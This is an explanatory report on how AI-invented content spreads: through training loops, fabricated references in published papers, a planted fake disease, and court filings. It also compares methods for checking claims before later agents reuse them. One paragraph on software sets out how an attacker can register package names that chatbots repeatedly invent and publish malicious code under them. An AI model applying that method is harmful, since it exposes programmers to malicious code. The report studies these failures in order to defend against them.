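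Garetto and colleagues built a more detailed model of this race, which they call the RGB model. It tracks answers to a new question, starting when no material about it exists. Red answers are bad, and green and blue ones are good. Copies of the answers pass between the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model, and people who receive answers post some of them on the web.

When someone is about to reuse an answer of colour *c*, they go ahead with probability

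*r* = (*q* + *C*) / (sum of *q* + *C* over all three colours)

Here *q* is the answer's quality (0.1 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.5 for blue), and *C* measures how carelessly people choose which answer to reuse. People are three times as likely to reuse a blue answer as a red one when *C* is 0.1, but only about 1.4 times as likely when *C* is 1.

Garetto and colleagues compared three scenarios. In the first, nobody uses AI. In the second, people reuse ten answers from the search engine for every one from the AI system, and check both carefully. In the third, they reuse ten AI answers for every one from the search engine, and check the AI answers much less. The share of bad answers among those reused on the web was about ten times as high in this careless scenario. Careful use of AI produced a smaller share than no AI, perhaps because the researchers assumed that people who compile training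 data keep out nearly all the bad answers.

The researchers chose the settings themselves and warn that only the comparisons are meaningful, not the absolute results. The careless scenario raises *C*, but it also puts ten times as many answers into the training set and doubles the proportion of AI answers that people reuse, which weakens the comparison. Raising *C* alone would show how much of the damage comes from careless checking.

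They also tried making the system more cautious, so that it often gave no answer while little was known. This made bad answers less likely to outnumber good ones early on, but left more questions unanswered. A confidence threshold involves the same trade-off, but in this system a wrong answer can also become a source for later ones.

Garetto and colleagues used Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers, as evidence of how long checking takes. Half of the answers that eventually ranked first appeared within 77 minutes of the question. But for 10% of questions, the best answer took more than a year to reach the top. Votes are an imperfect measure of truth, and people may have been in no hurry to vote on obscure questions. Still, a model is most likely to have gaps in its knowledge on obscure questions, and it can answer them in seconds.

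### Machine-written, uniform or false?

Discussions of this loop often conflate machine authorship, uniformity and invention, which can occur separately. The merged articles were machine-written, but most of them were correct. Ten journalists who copy the same press release produce uniform articles without a language model, and an engineer can make up a seal interval without one.

| Experiment | Did machine-written text spread? | Did the text become more uniform? | Did false answers become more common? |
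|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, but existing errors became fixed |
| Yu and colleagues, merged articles | Yes | Not measured directly | No |
| Yu and colleagues, falsified articles | Partly with BM25, hardly at all with the model ranker | Not measured directly | Perhaps slightly with BM25 |
| Druck and Smith | Yes, partly by design | Yes | Not measured |

The experiments give strong evidence that machine-written text can take over search results, and good evidence that answers then become more uniform. The most worrying result about falsehood is that the right answer disappeared from the search results for questions the models had already got wrong.

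The two experiments that measured accuracy may also understate the danger from confabulation, because they used questions with known answers and usually started with some correct documents. For the invented seal interval, there would be no correct page to retrieve. A more relevant test would be to plant one false detail on a subject that the real sources don't cover, then count how many answers and new documents repeat it in each round.

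## How far has invented content spread in published work?

Researchers have identified thousands of published papers that cite nonexistent works, and estimates of the total are much higher. These references are still a tiny share of all references. There is far less evidence that later authors reuse them.

### Why count references?

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied references because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title, while most other claims are harder to check. They think science is close to the best case for catching invented content, because it has large catalogues and several layers of review. They expect inventions to be caught less often in government reports and company records.

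Counting citations to works that cannot be found leaves out citations to real works that do not support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common. A search can also miss a real work because its title is misspelled, translated or obscure. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated.

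### Two large audits

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They took 2.47 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how their software worked:

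1. It looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the title on record with the title in the paper.
2. Where the two differed, it applied filters to remove false alarms.
3. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If a title turned up, the software recorded a wrong identifier. If none of the four had it, the software recorded a fabricated reference.

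An AI-assisted audit of 97.1 million references classified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 medical papers. About 91% of these classifications were right, according to the team's own validation, which would leave roughly 3,700 real cases. Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Because some papers contain several, the share of affected papers was lower, rising from one in 2,828 to one in 277. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

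The same team later found a similar trend outside medicine. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the team checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. More than a third of the fabricated references were in 27 papers.

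Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central's open-access papers. They searched two catalogues for each cited title, used GPT-4o-mini to discard references to news articles and other non-academic documents, and then looked for the rest in Google Scholar.

They attributed only the increase in unmatched references since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to language models, because some references had always gone unmatched, at a fairly steady rate until then. If 2 in every 1,000 references went unmatched before ChatGPT and 6 in every 1,000 three years later, they would count 4 in every 1,000 as hallucinated.

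By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% on PubMed Central. Multiplying each rate by the number of references gave about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. Zhao and colleagues extended the growth curve to December to estimate a total of 146,932 for 2025, so the last four months of that total are a forecast. The largest part, from PubMed Central, also seems to be scaled up from the 10% sample, because the sample contains too few references to produce it.

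As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, without using language models. The share of these that did not exist roughly matched Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

### Why the totals are so far apart

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Three preprint archives and a sample of open-access biomedical papers, 2020 to August 2025 |
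| References checked | Those with a PubMed identifier | Academic references with a title |
| What counts as invented | A title missing from all four catalogues | The rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 |
| Result | 4,046, counted one by one over three years | 146,932 in 2025, estimated and partly forecast |

The choice of papers explains only part of the difference, because the two teams' rates differ even within the same archive, PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers there in late 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, which makes the rate roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for August 2025 is 27 per 10,000 references, about 20 times as high.

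Most of that gap probably comes from the requirement for a PubMed identifier. PubMed has no record of a paper that does not exist, so an invented reference has an identifier only if a model made one up or somebody attached the wrong one. Topaz and colleagues left out 28.5 million references without identifiers, nearly a quarter of the total, and these are likely to include most of the invented ones. If about 1% of them were invented, they would account for the whole gap. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations. It adds that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it missed.

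Zhao and colleagues' matching rules miss some invented references, because they accept titles that are a few characters off and skip references that give no title (18% of the total). But their excess could include real works if catalogues have become slower to index new papers. Topaz and colleagues' list is more useful to an editor who wants to correct particular papers, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate gives a better idea of the scale.

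La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* reports a separate estimate by the journal *Nature*, which had software screen 4,000 papers from five large publishers and then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 contained an invalid reference, or about one in 62 of the papers screened. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications of 2025 would be affected. Topaz and colleagues' figure for 2025 was one in 458.

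### How much of this comes from language models?

The timing suggests that language models are the cause. In both audits, the steep rise began in mid-2024, late enough for authors to have adopted chatbots and for journals to have published the resulting papers. Zhao and colleagues also ran a detector of machine-written text on arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more signs of machine writing tended to have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs.

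Hallucinated references also appear in papers by computational linguists, who study language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with such references at three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

Zhao and colleagues' baseline removes typing and indexing errors only if those errors stayed constant. If authors began citing more obscure works after 2022, the method would count some of those works as hallucinations. The students' search makes a large error of this kind unlikely, but the method still cannot show that a language model wrote any particular reference.

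Topaz and colleagues identified specific fabricated references but could not determine what caused them. Besides language models, one possible source is paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. The team found two authors at the core of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap.

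Careless use is probably more common than fraud. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many were likely honest mistakes (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz has made the same mistake, and told CBS News that the phony reference got past several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

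### Do later authors reuse invented references?

Journals seldom remove invented references when they publish a preprint. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This does not show that the references spread to other authors.

One paper in the Lancet audit had 18 fake references out of 30. There is some evidence that later research draws on papers with fake references. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz says that other papers already cite some of them, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and often guide treatment. He doesn't say how many.

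Invented works can also acquire catalogue entries. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked "CITATION". That record can then collect citations, and Tay describes a nonexistent paper that has 43. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that cited it.

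Zhao and colleagues found that such citation-only entries have become much more common since 2024. This increase does not show that references are being reused, because a single paper can be enough to create an entry, and they counted entries however few papers mentioned them. Their method also treats a title as real if Google Scholar shows at least three citations to it. The count of hallucinations would therefore miss an invented reference that later authors copied widely, so the audit is a poor measure of how many invented references spread through copying.

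People were citing nonexistent papers long before chatbots. Some of the 43 citations in Tay's example come from papers dated 2019 and 2021, although Tay is not sure those dates are right. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes a made-up article in a made-up journal, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had almost 400 citations.

### Copied, or invented twice?

A model may invent the same reference more than once, so two papers can contain the same false reference without either author having copied it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which ChatGPT, when asked again, returned the same fabricated titles with different years and PubMed identifiers.

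Models also tend to reuse the same invented names. La Nación reports that researchers at the University of Warsaw and Samsung found that Claude tends to group the fictional experts Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor, while Gemini often pairs Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova. The researchers found 1,655 records that credit academic works to authors who appear to be fictional. Some had reached DataCite, which registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers for academic documents. A reader who saw Elena Vasquez's name on several unrelated papers might conclude that she was an established expert.

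Different models seldom invent the same reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. When it kept only the citations that at least three models agreed on, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. A false reference that keeps appearing is therefore more likely to come from one model, or from copying, than from several models making the same mistake.

The details of a nonexistent reference can help show whether it was invented more than once or copied. Suppose two papers cite the same nonexistent article on pump seals. If they give different years and volume numbers, a model probably invented the article twice. If they give the same volume and pages and misspell the author's name in the same way, one paper probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Topaz and colleagues' list would be a good place to try this comparison.

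Removing a false reference from a much-read paper stops people from copying it from there, but a model that tends to invent that reference can do so again even after every copy is gone.

### An invented disease

The clearest example of a false claim passing from a document to a chatbot and then into another document began as a hoax. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team planted it in two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*.

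Within weeks, chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini were discussing bixonimania as if it were real, according to Futurism. Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light.

People wrote this falsehood, so it is not a confabulation, and the experiment does not measure how often models invent diseases. It does show that a few unreviewed pages can put a false claim into chatbots' answers when no other source covers the subject, a case that the simulations of retrieval mostly left out. One hoax cannot show how often this happens, though. The people who wrote the *Cureus* paper could also have found the preprints through an ordinary search, so the last step may not have involved a chatbot.

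### Courts, official reports and software

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a long-running public database of legal decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of these cases involve people representing themselves.

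The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and does not think the total is large. The fall may shrink as Charlotin learns of more cases from recent months. The total is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) notes that many inventions go unnoticed, that judges do not mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

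These figures measure detection more than spread. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case in a filing, but few readers of a scientific paper have as much reason to check its references. The fall in court cases therefore does not contradict the rise in papers, particularly as papers are published months after they are written.

Official reports may spread inventions further because other people trust and cite them. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. A health ministry might repeat one of that paper's conclusions and cite the World Bank without checking the paper's references. Neither audit would flag the ministry's citation, because the World Bank paper is real, even if the evidence behind the conclusion did not exist.

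In software, a chatbot that repeatedly invents the same name can be dangerous even if nobody copies the name into other work. Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of other people's code, and install them by name from public indexes. If a chatbot recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can ask the chatbot common programming questions, find a name it repeatedly invents, and publish a malicious package under that name. The next programmer who follows the chatbot's advice will install it.

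Strong models still invented software components in the HalluHard test. Once an attacker registers a made-up package name, looking it up in the package index no longer shows that a model invented it, because the package now exists.

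## When should a claim be checked before it is reused?

The best time to check a claim is before another program or person rewrites it, while its wording and figures are still easy to compare with a source.

The type of check matters as well as its timing. Some checks compare a claim with an outside source, while others only compare it with more output from the same model. Checks without an outside source can detect a model's uncertainty, but they often miss errors that the model makes consistently.

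### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, measures how much the meaning of a model's answer changes when the model answers again. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. Another language model makes these judgments.
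3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group, and compute the entropy:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over all groups)

Suppose that, of ten answers about the pump seal, five are 12 months, three are 18 and two are 24. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This is the simpler version of the method. The standard version also uses the probability the model gave each answer, but the two perform about equally well.

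The software splits a longer text, such as a biography, into separate claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers every question three more times.

Farquhar and colleagues tested short answers on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, the method had a 79% chance of rating a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. But the software can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

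### When all ten answers agree on a falsehood

A semantic entropy of 0 shows only that the answers agree, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that they may all be wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It scored only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The method therefore works best for errors that fit Farquhar's narrow definition of confabulation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead defines confabulation as an error that persists however someone rephrases the question. By that definition, the answers about sotorasib, some of which were right, would not count as confabulations. Anyone comparing detection rates needs to know which kind of error the researchers counted.

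A falsehood in the context can also make every answer agree, as in the example of the invented restaurant. Without the wiki page that gives the 18-month interval, answers about the pump might vary again. A better way to test a suspicious claim would therefore be to remove it from the context before sampling.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured a milder form of this problem within single long answers. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. A detector with a fixed entropy threshold would therefore tend to miss more of the later claims, which were also far more numerous (10,900 against 2,858). How much worse it would be at separating true claims from false ones also depends on the entropy of true claims at the same points in the text.

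### Continuing the conversation

Another approach is to keep the conversation going and look for signs that the model is wavering. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, call their version SpikeScore. Software asks the model follow-up questions until it has given 20 answers, including the original. A small network trained on the model's internal activity estimates how likely each answer is to be a hallucination. SpikeScore is the largest value of

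|*S*ₖ₊₁ − 2*S*ₖ + *S*ₖ₋₁|

where *S*ₖ is the estimate for answer *k*. Estimates of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.6 + 0.2| = 1.1, which is a sharp spike. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0.

On average, conversations that began with a hallucinated answer had more than twice the SpikeScore of those that began with a true one. Deng and colleagues trained the network on one collection of questions and tested it on five others. SpikeScore's average accuracy in these tests ranged from 0.75 to 0.79 across the four models, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for semantic entropy. Its lead over ICR Probe, another detector that uses a model's internal activity, was about four points for two of the models and a point or less for the other two.

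This result is compatible with the finding that models stick to their earlier mistakes. SpikeScore depends on the sharpest change in 20 turns, so a model could repeat an error most of the time and still score high. Its answers may also be less stable when follow-up questions invite it to reconsider than when a user simply carries on.

Deng and colleagues also tested answers based on retrieved documents, where SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.87. They used documents from standard datasets and did not plant an invented claim in them. If a model rereads the false wiki page at every turn, its answers may stay consistent.

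### Checking a draft without rereading it

In chain-of-verification, the method that made output more varied in Banerjee's experiment, the model answers questions about its own draft and then revises it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

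Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, write biographies, and an automated checker then looked for support for each fact. Having the model check its own draft worked better when it could not see the draft while answering the check questions.

| Version | Facts with support | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers written together, with the draft in the context | 60.8% | 12.8 |
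| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version shortened the biographies, mostly by removing unsupported facts. Multiplying the number of facts by the share that were supported gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in the draft, and 8.8 and 3.5 after revision. Lists of people lost a larger share of their correct content. The version that did best on that task removed about three-quarters of the wrong names but also a third of the right ones.

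Chain-of-verification can only bring out knowledge that a model already has. Polat, Kurban and colleagues tested it on much newer models in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) and found no benefit for chemical facts. In one test, a simpler request to criticise and revise the answer fixed 35 wrong values but spoiled 55 correct ones.

Training may help models check their own claims. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to verify facts before answering. It reports fewer hallucinations with little loss of correct answers, whereas the comparison methods reduced errors mainly by having the model decline to answer.

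### Looking up each claim

Polat and colleagues got much better results by using outside databases. Their software picks out each checkable claim, such as a molecular formula, and looks it up. If the claim doesn't match the database, the software gives the model the correct value and prompts it to rewrite the answer.

Across four models, this reduced the share of wrong formulas from 22% to 4%. Most of the gain came from two open models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%. GPT-5.5's was only 1% to begin with.

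Polat and colleagues use a formula to show where the gain comes from:

errors after checking = *e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*fb*

Here *e* is the original error rate, *d* is the share of errors that the check detects, and *r* is the share of detected errors that the model then repairs. The second part covers the harm from false alarms, where *f* is the share of correct claims that the check wrongly flags and *b* is the share of those that the model spoils when it rewrites them. For molecular formulas, *e* was 0.22, *d* was 0.82 and *r* was 0.97. Without false alarms, the predicted error rate is 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

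Once the software had flagged an error and supplied the right value, models fixed it 80% to 97% of the time. The software's detection rate varied much more, from 19% to 94%, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, it caught almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors because the model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the software could not read.

The researchers also used disagreement between repeated answers to find errors that the database check had missed. For formation energies, which measure how stable a material is, this raised detection from 19% to about 94% where the software could extract the values. Accuracy did not improve, because the extra flags didn't include the correct value and the model often replaced one wrong number with another.

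Claim-by-claim checking has also worked in medicine. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 284 confirmed hallucinations in a system's first answers. After the system checked and corrected its claims, 32 final answers (1.7%) still contained a real error. The whole project cost about $50. Comparing 284 with 32 slightly overstates the improvement, because the first number counts hallucinations and the second counts answers, which can each contain several.

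### How a false figure passes through four agents

Many systems divide work among agents, which are models with separate roles that pass text to one another. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four to write financial reports. They illustrate the problem with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold:

1. The Researcher, which extracts figures from company filings, passes on a cost of $71.2 billion. The true figure is $63.1 billion.
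2. The Analyst has only the Researcher's text, and calculates that costs rose by 8.3%.
3. The Writer turns this into a story about "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions.
4. The Reviewer has no source documents, finds the report consistent, and approves it as well-structured analysis.

By the example's numbers, a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion means costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. The true figure would then represent a 4% fall, so the report explains a rise that did not happen. A reader who checked only whether the explanation sounded reasonable would miss the error.

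Singh and Pawar measured how often this happens using 140 questions about real filings. After the Researcher had finished, software altered 346 figures, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then looked for the errors at each stage by asking GPT-4o to spot suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and by using a simple program to compare the numbers with reference figures.

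| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by number matching |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting makes errors harder to detect. This is plausible, but the percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that a later agent dropped. In a second version of the chain, which used a different model, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. If the first chain lost a similar share, GPT-4o may have found most of the errors that remained, and much of the apparent decline in detection would be due to dropped figures. A dropped figure can still leave a false conclusion behind, though, as would happen if the Writer kept the 8.3% but left out the $71.2 billion.

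### Does checking earlier work better?

Singh and Pawar used the second chain to compare three arrangements: no checks, a number-matching check at the end, and the same kind of check between each pair of agents.

| | No check | Final check | Checks between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
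| Text quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks between agents clearly helped, but the comparison makes timing look more important than it is. The final check could flag an error but not correct it, whereas the earlier checks sent corrections to the next agent. The 58.4% is therefore more or less a second measurement of the chain without checks. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for revision with the same corrections.

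The checks also had reference figures to compare with, and the errors were planted. The smallest changes to dollar amounts were 15%, far outside the 2% difference the checks allowed. A real model might instead report a figure from the wrong year, which number matching could miss because the figure appears in the filing. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test errors smaller than 5%, which may be more common in some fields.

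Separately, Singh and Pawar's mathematical model of the chain underestimates how many errors survive. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the 346 errors, and the model multiplies these rates to predict that 10.6% survive. Multiplying would be valid if each later rate covered only the errors that had passed the earlier checks, but each was measured on all 346. In fact, 23.1% of the errors passed every check, because the first check caught 261 and the later two caught only 5 of the remaining 85.

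The final survival rate was 16.2%, lower than 23.1%, because some figures that no check had caught dropped out of the text anyway. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference between 10.6% and 16.2% to numbers that changed format, but the invalid multiplication is a simpler explanation for the wrong prediction.

The 10.7% that the last check caught also looks worse than it was, because few altered figures were left for it to find. Dividing each check's catches by the share of altered figures still in the text gives a rough correction:

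| Text checked | Share of all errors caught | Altered figures still in the text | Share of remaining figures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | about 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | about 43% |

On this measure, detection hardly changed after the Analyst's calculations but fell sharply once the Writer turned the figures into prose. Even this measure may overstate the effect of prose, because earlier checks had often missed the errors that reached that stage, and those errors were probably harder to catch.

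Even without the mathematical model, checking early is practical because claims are easier to verify before others are built on them. A program can check "$71.2 billion" by matching it to a line in a filing. To check "8.3%", it also has to find last year's figure and redo the calculation. To check "significant cost headwinds", it has to work out which figures the phrase rests on. A final check with access to the filings could do all this, but it would take more work, and correcting a wrong figure would mean rewriting everything built on it.

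Singh and Pawar recommend applying the same principle to saved memory by checking a claim before storing it. *Vestrum* (2026) describes an agent system that checks its notebook this way, comparing each entry with the original material and repairing any that do not match, so later answers use the corrected note. An earlier version checked final answers instead and changed 12 of them, repairing 6 errors and creating 4. The developers did not compare the two versions directly, so this does not prove that checking the notebook is more accurate. But correcting a note once is less work than correcting every answer that relies on it.

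### When later agents repair errors

Passing text through more agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last.

Individual claims were also followed from one model to the next. In about 55% of cases, the next model corrected the claim or weakened a hallucination, while in 7.3% it made a hallucination worse. In another 15.2%, it deleted the claim or made a correct one wrong.

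However, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score and accuracy can fall together because the hallucination score partly measures how closely claims resemble a set of reference facts. A true detail missing from that set can raise the score, and a model can lower it by cutting details or making them vaguer. A single model given retrieved documents scored about 0.8 for accuracy, higher than the three-model chain.

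The main results also don't separate the effect of a model's position in the chain from the effect of the model itself. In those results, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so the score might have fallen simply because Llama's answers score lower. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of final model clearly matters. But lower scores are better, and even the chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, which suggests that reading earlier answers may help too.

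Several differences could explain why Jamshidi's agents often repaired errors while Singh and Pawar's passed them on. Jamshidi's agents saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics, such as photosynthesis, were ones a model could know about from training. In Singh and Pawar's study, the agents after the Researcher had no access to Boeing's filing and were unlikely to remember the exact figure. Jamshidi's agents were also revising answers, which gives a model more reason to question a claim than calculating a percentage from a figure, a task that mostly encourages it to accept the figure.

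An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by planting the same error in both kinds of chain and varying whether later agents can see the source. Jamshidi and colleagues describe plans for runs with planted errors and for chains of five to seven models, but report no separate results for either.

### What checking costs

False alarms matter most when a model is already accurate. Suppose 2% of its claims are wrong, and a check detects 80% of these errors and repairs 90% of those it detects. By Polat's formula, that removes 1.44 errors per 100 claims. If the check also flags 5% of the correct claims and the model makes 30% of those wrong, it adds 1.47 errors, leaving the text slightly worse than before.

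Even an authoritative reference can be misleading. Polat and colleagues used software to compare models' answers about band gaps, an electrical property of materials, with a database. The software flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database contained theoretical ones, which are usually lower. A second checker does not always help either. In the cardiology study, two checkers both rejected 113 claims that the researchers' audit found to be sound.

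The amount of extra work also varies widely:

| Check | Extra work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | No outside source |
| SpikeScore | 19 more answers | Access to the model's internal activity, and labelled examples |
| Chain-of-verification | Check questions, their answers and a revision | A model that knows the facts |
| Database lookup | About 75% more text generation in Polat's test | A database that covers the claim |
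| Number matching between agents | About 0.9 seconds for three checks | Reference figures |

The 0.9 seconds in Singh and Pawar's test came from limits on how often the software could contact the model, and each agent took 3 to 5 seconds anyway. But the reference figures were already available in that test, and finding the right page of a filing could take much longer than comparing two numbers.

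Checking can also leave gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an altered figure, the next agent removed the wrong value without inserting the right one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the drop in text quality from 4.44 with a final check to 3.93 with checks between agents. That drop is hard to interpret because the scores also differed by 0.28 between reports with a final check and reports with no check (4.16), though both went through the same four agents. This suggests a lot of random variation. The quality score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

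Claims are hardest to check when there is no reference to compare them with, as when a model proposes what might fill a gap in the historical record. Asking another model to judge such claims is not a reliable substitute. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, cites a test in which language models used as judges were less than 55% accurate and did worst at verifying evidence. Measures of confidence can also mislead. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that one such measure showed more confidence in false citations than in true ones, and warns that a threshold set for one subject may not suit another.

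## How can speculation be kept apart from fact in shared sources?

The most direct way to keep speculation apart from fact is to label it, store it separately, and move a claim into the factual sources only when someone finds a document that supports it. No one seems to have published a test of this arrangement as a whole. Companies and regulators have worked far more on marking text as machine-written, which is a different task, because machine-written text can be true and people speculate too.

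### Labelling a guess

One model proposed that Hattie Coles, the invented schoolteacher with a gap in her timeline, moved to Chicago to teach at a larger school. An archive that wanted to keep this proposal as a lead could store it like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Coles may have moved to Chicago in 1906 to teach at a larger school. |
| Status | Speculation |
| Produced by | Name and version of the model, the prompt and the date |
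| Evidence that limits it | Speech in Georgia, 1903; boarding house in Chicago, 1909 |
| Details without a source | The year of the move, the larger school, the reason for leaving |
| What could settle it | Payroll of the Chicago schools; minutes of the Georgia school board |
| Checked by | Nobody yet |
| Allowed use | Guiding research, but not answering questions |

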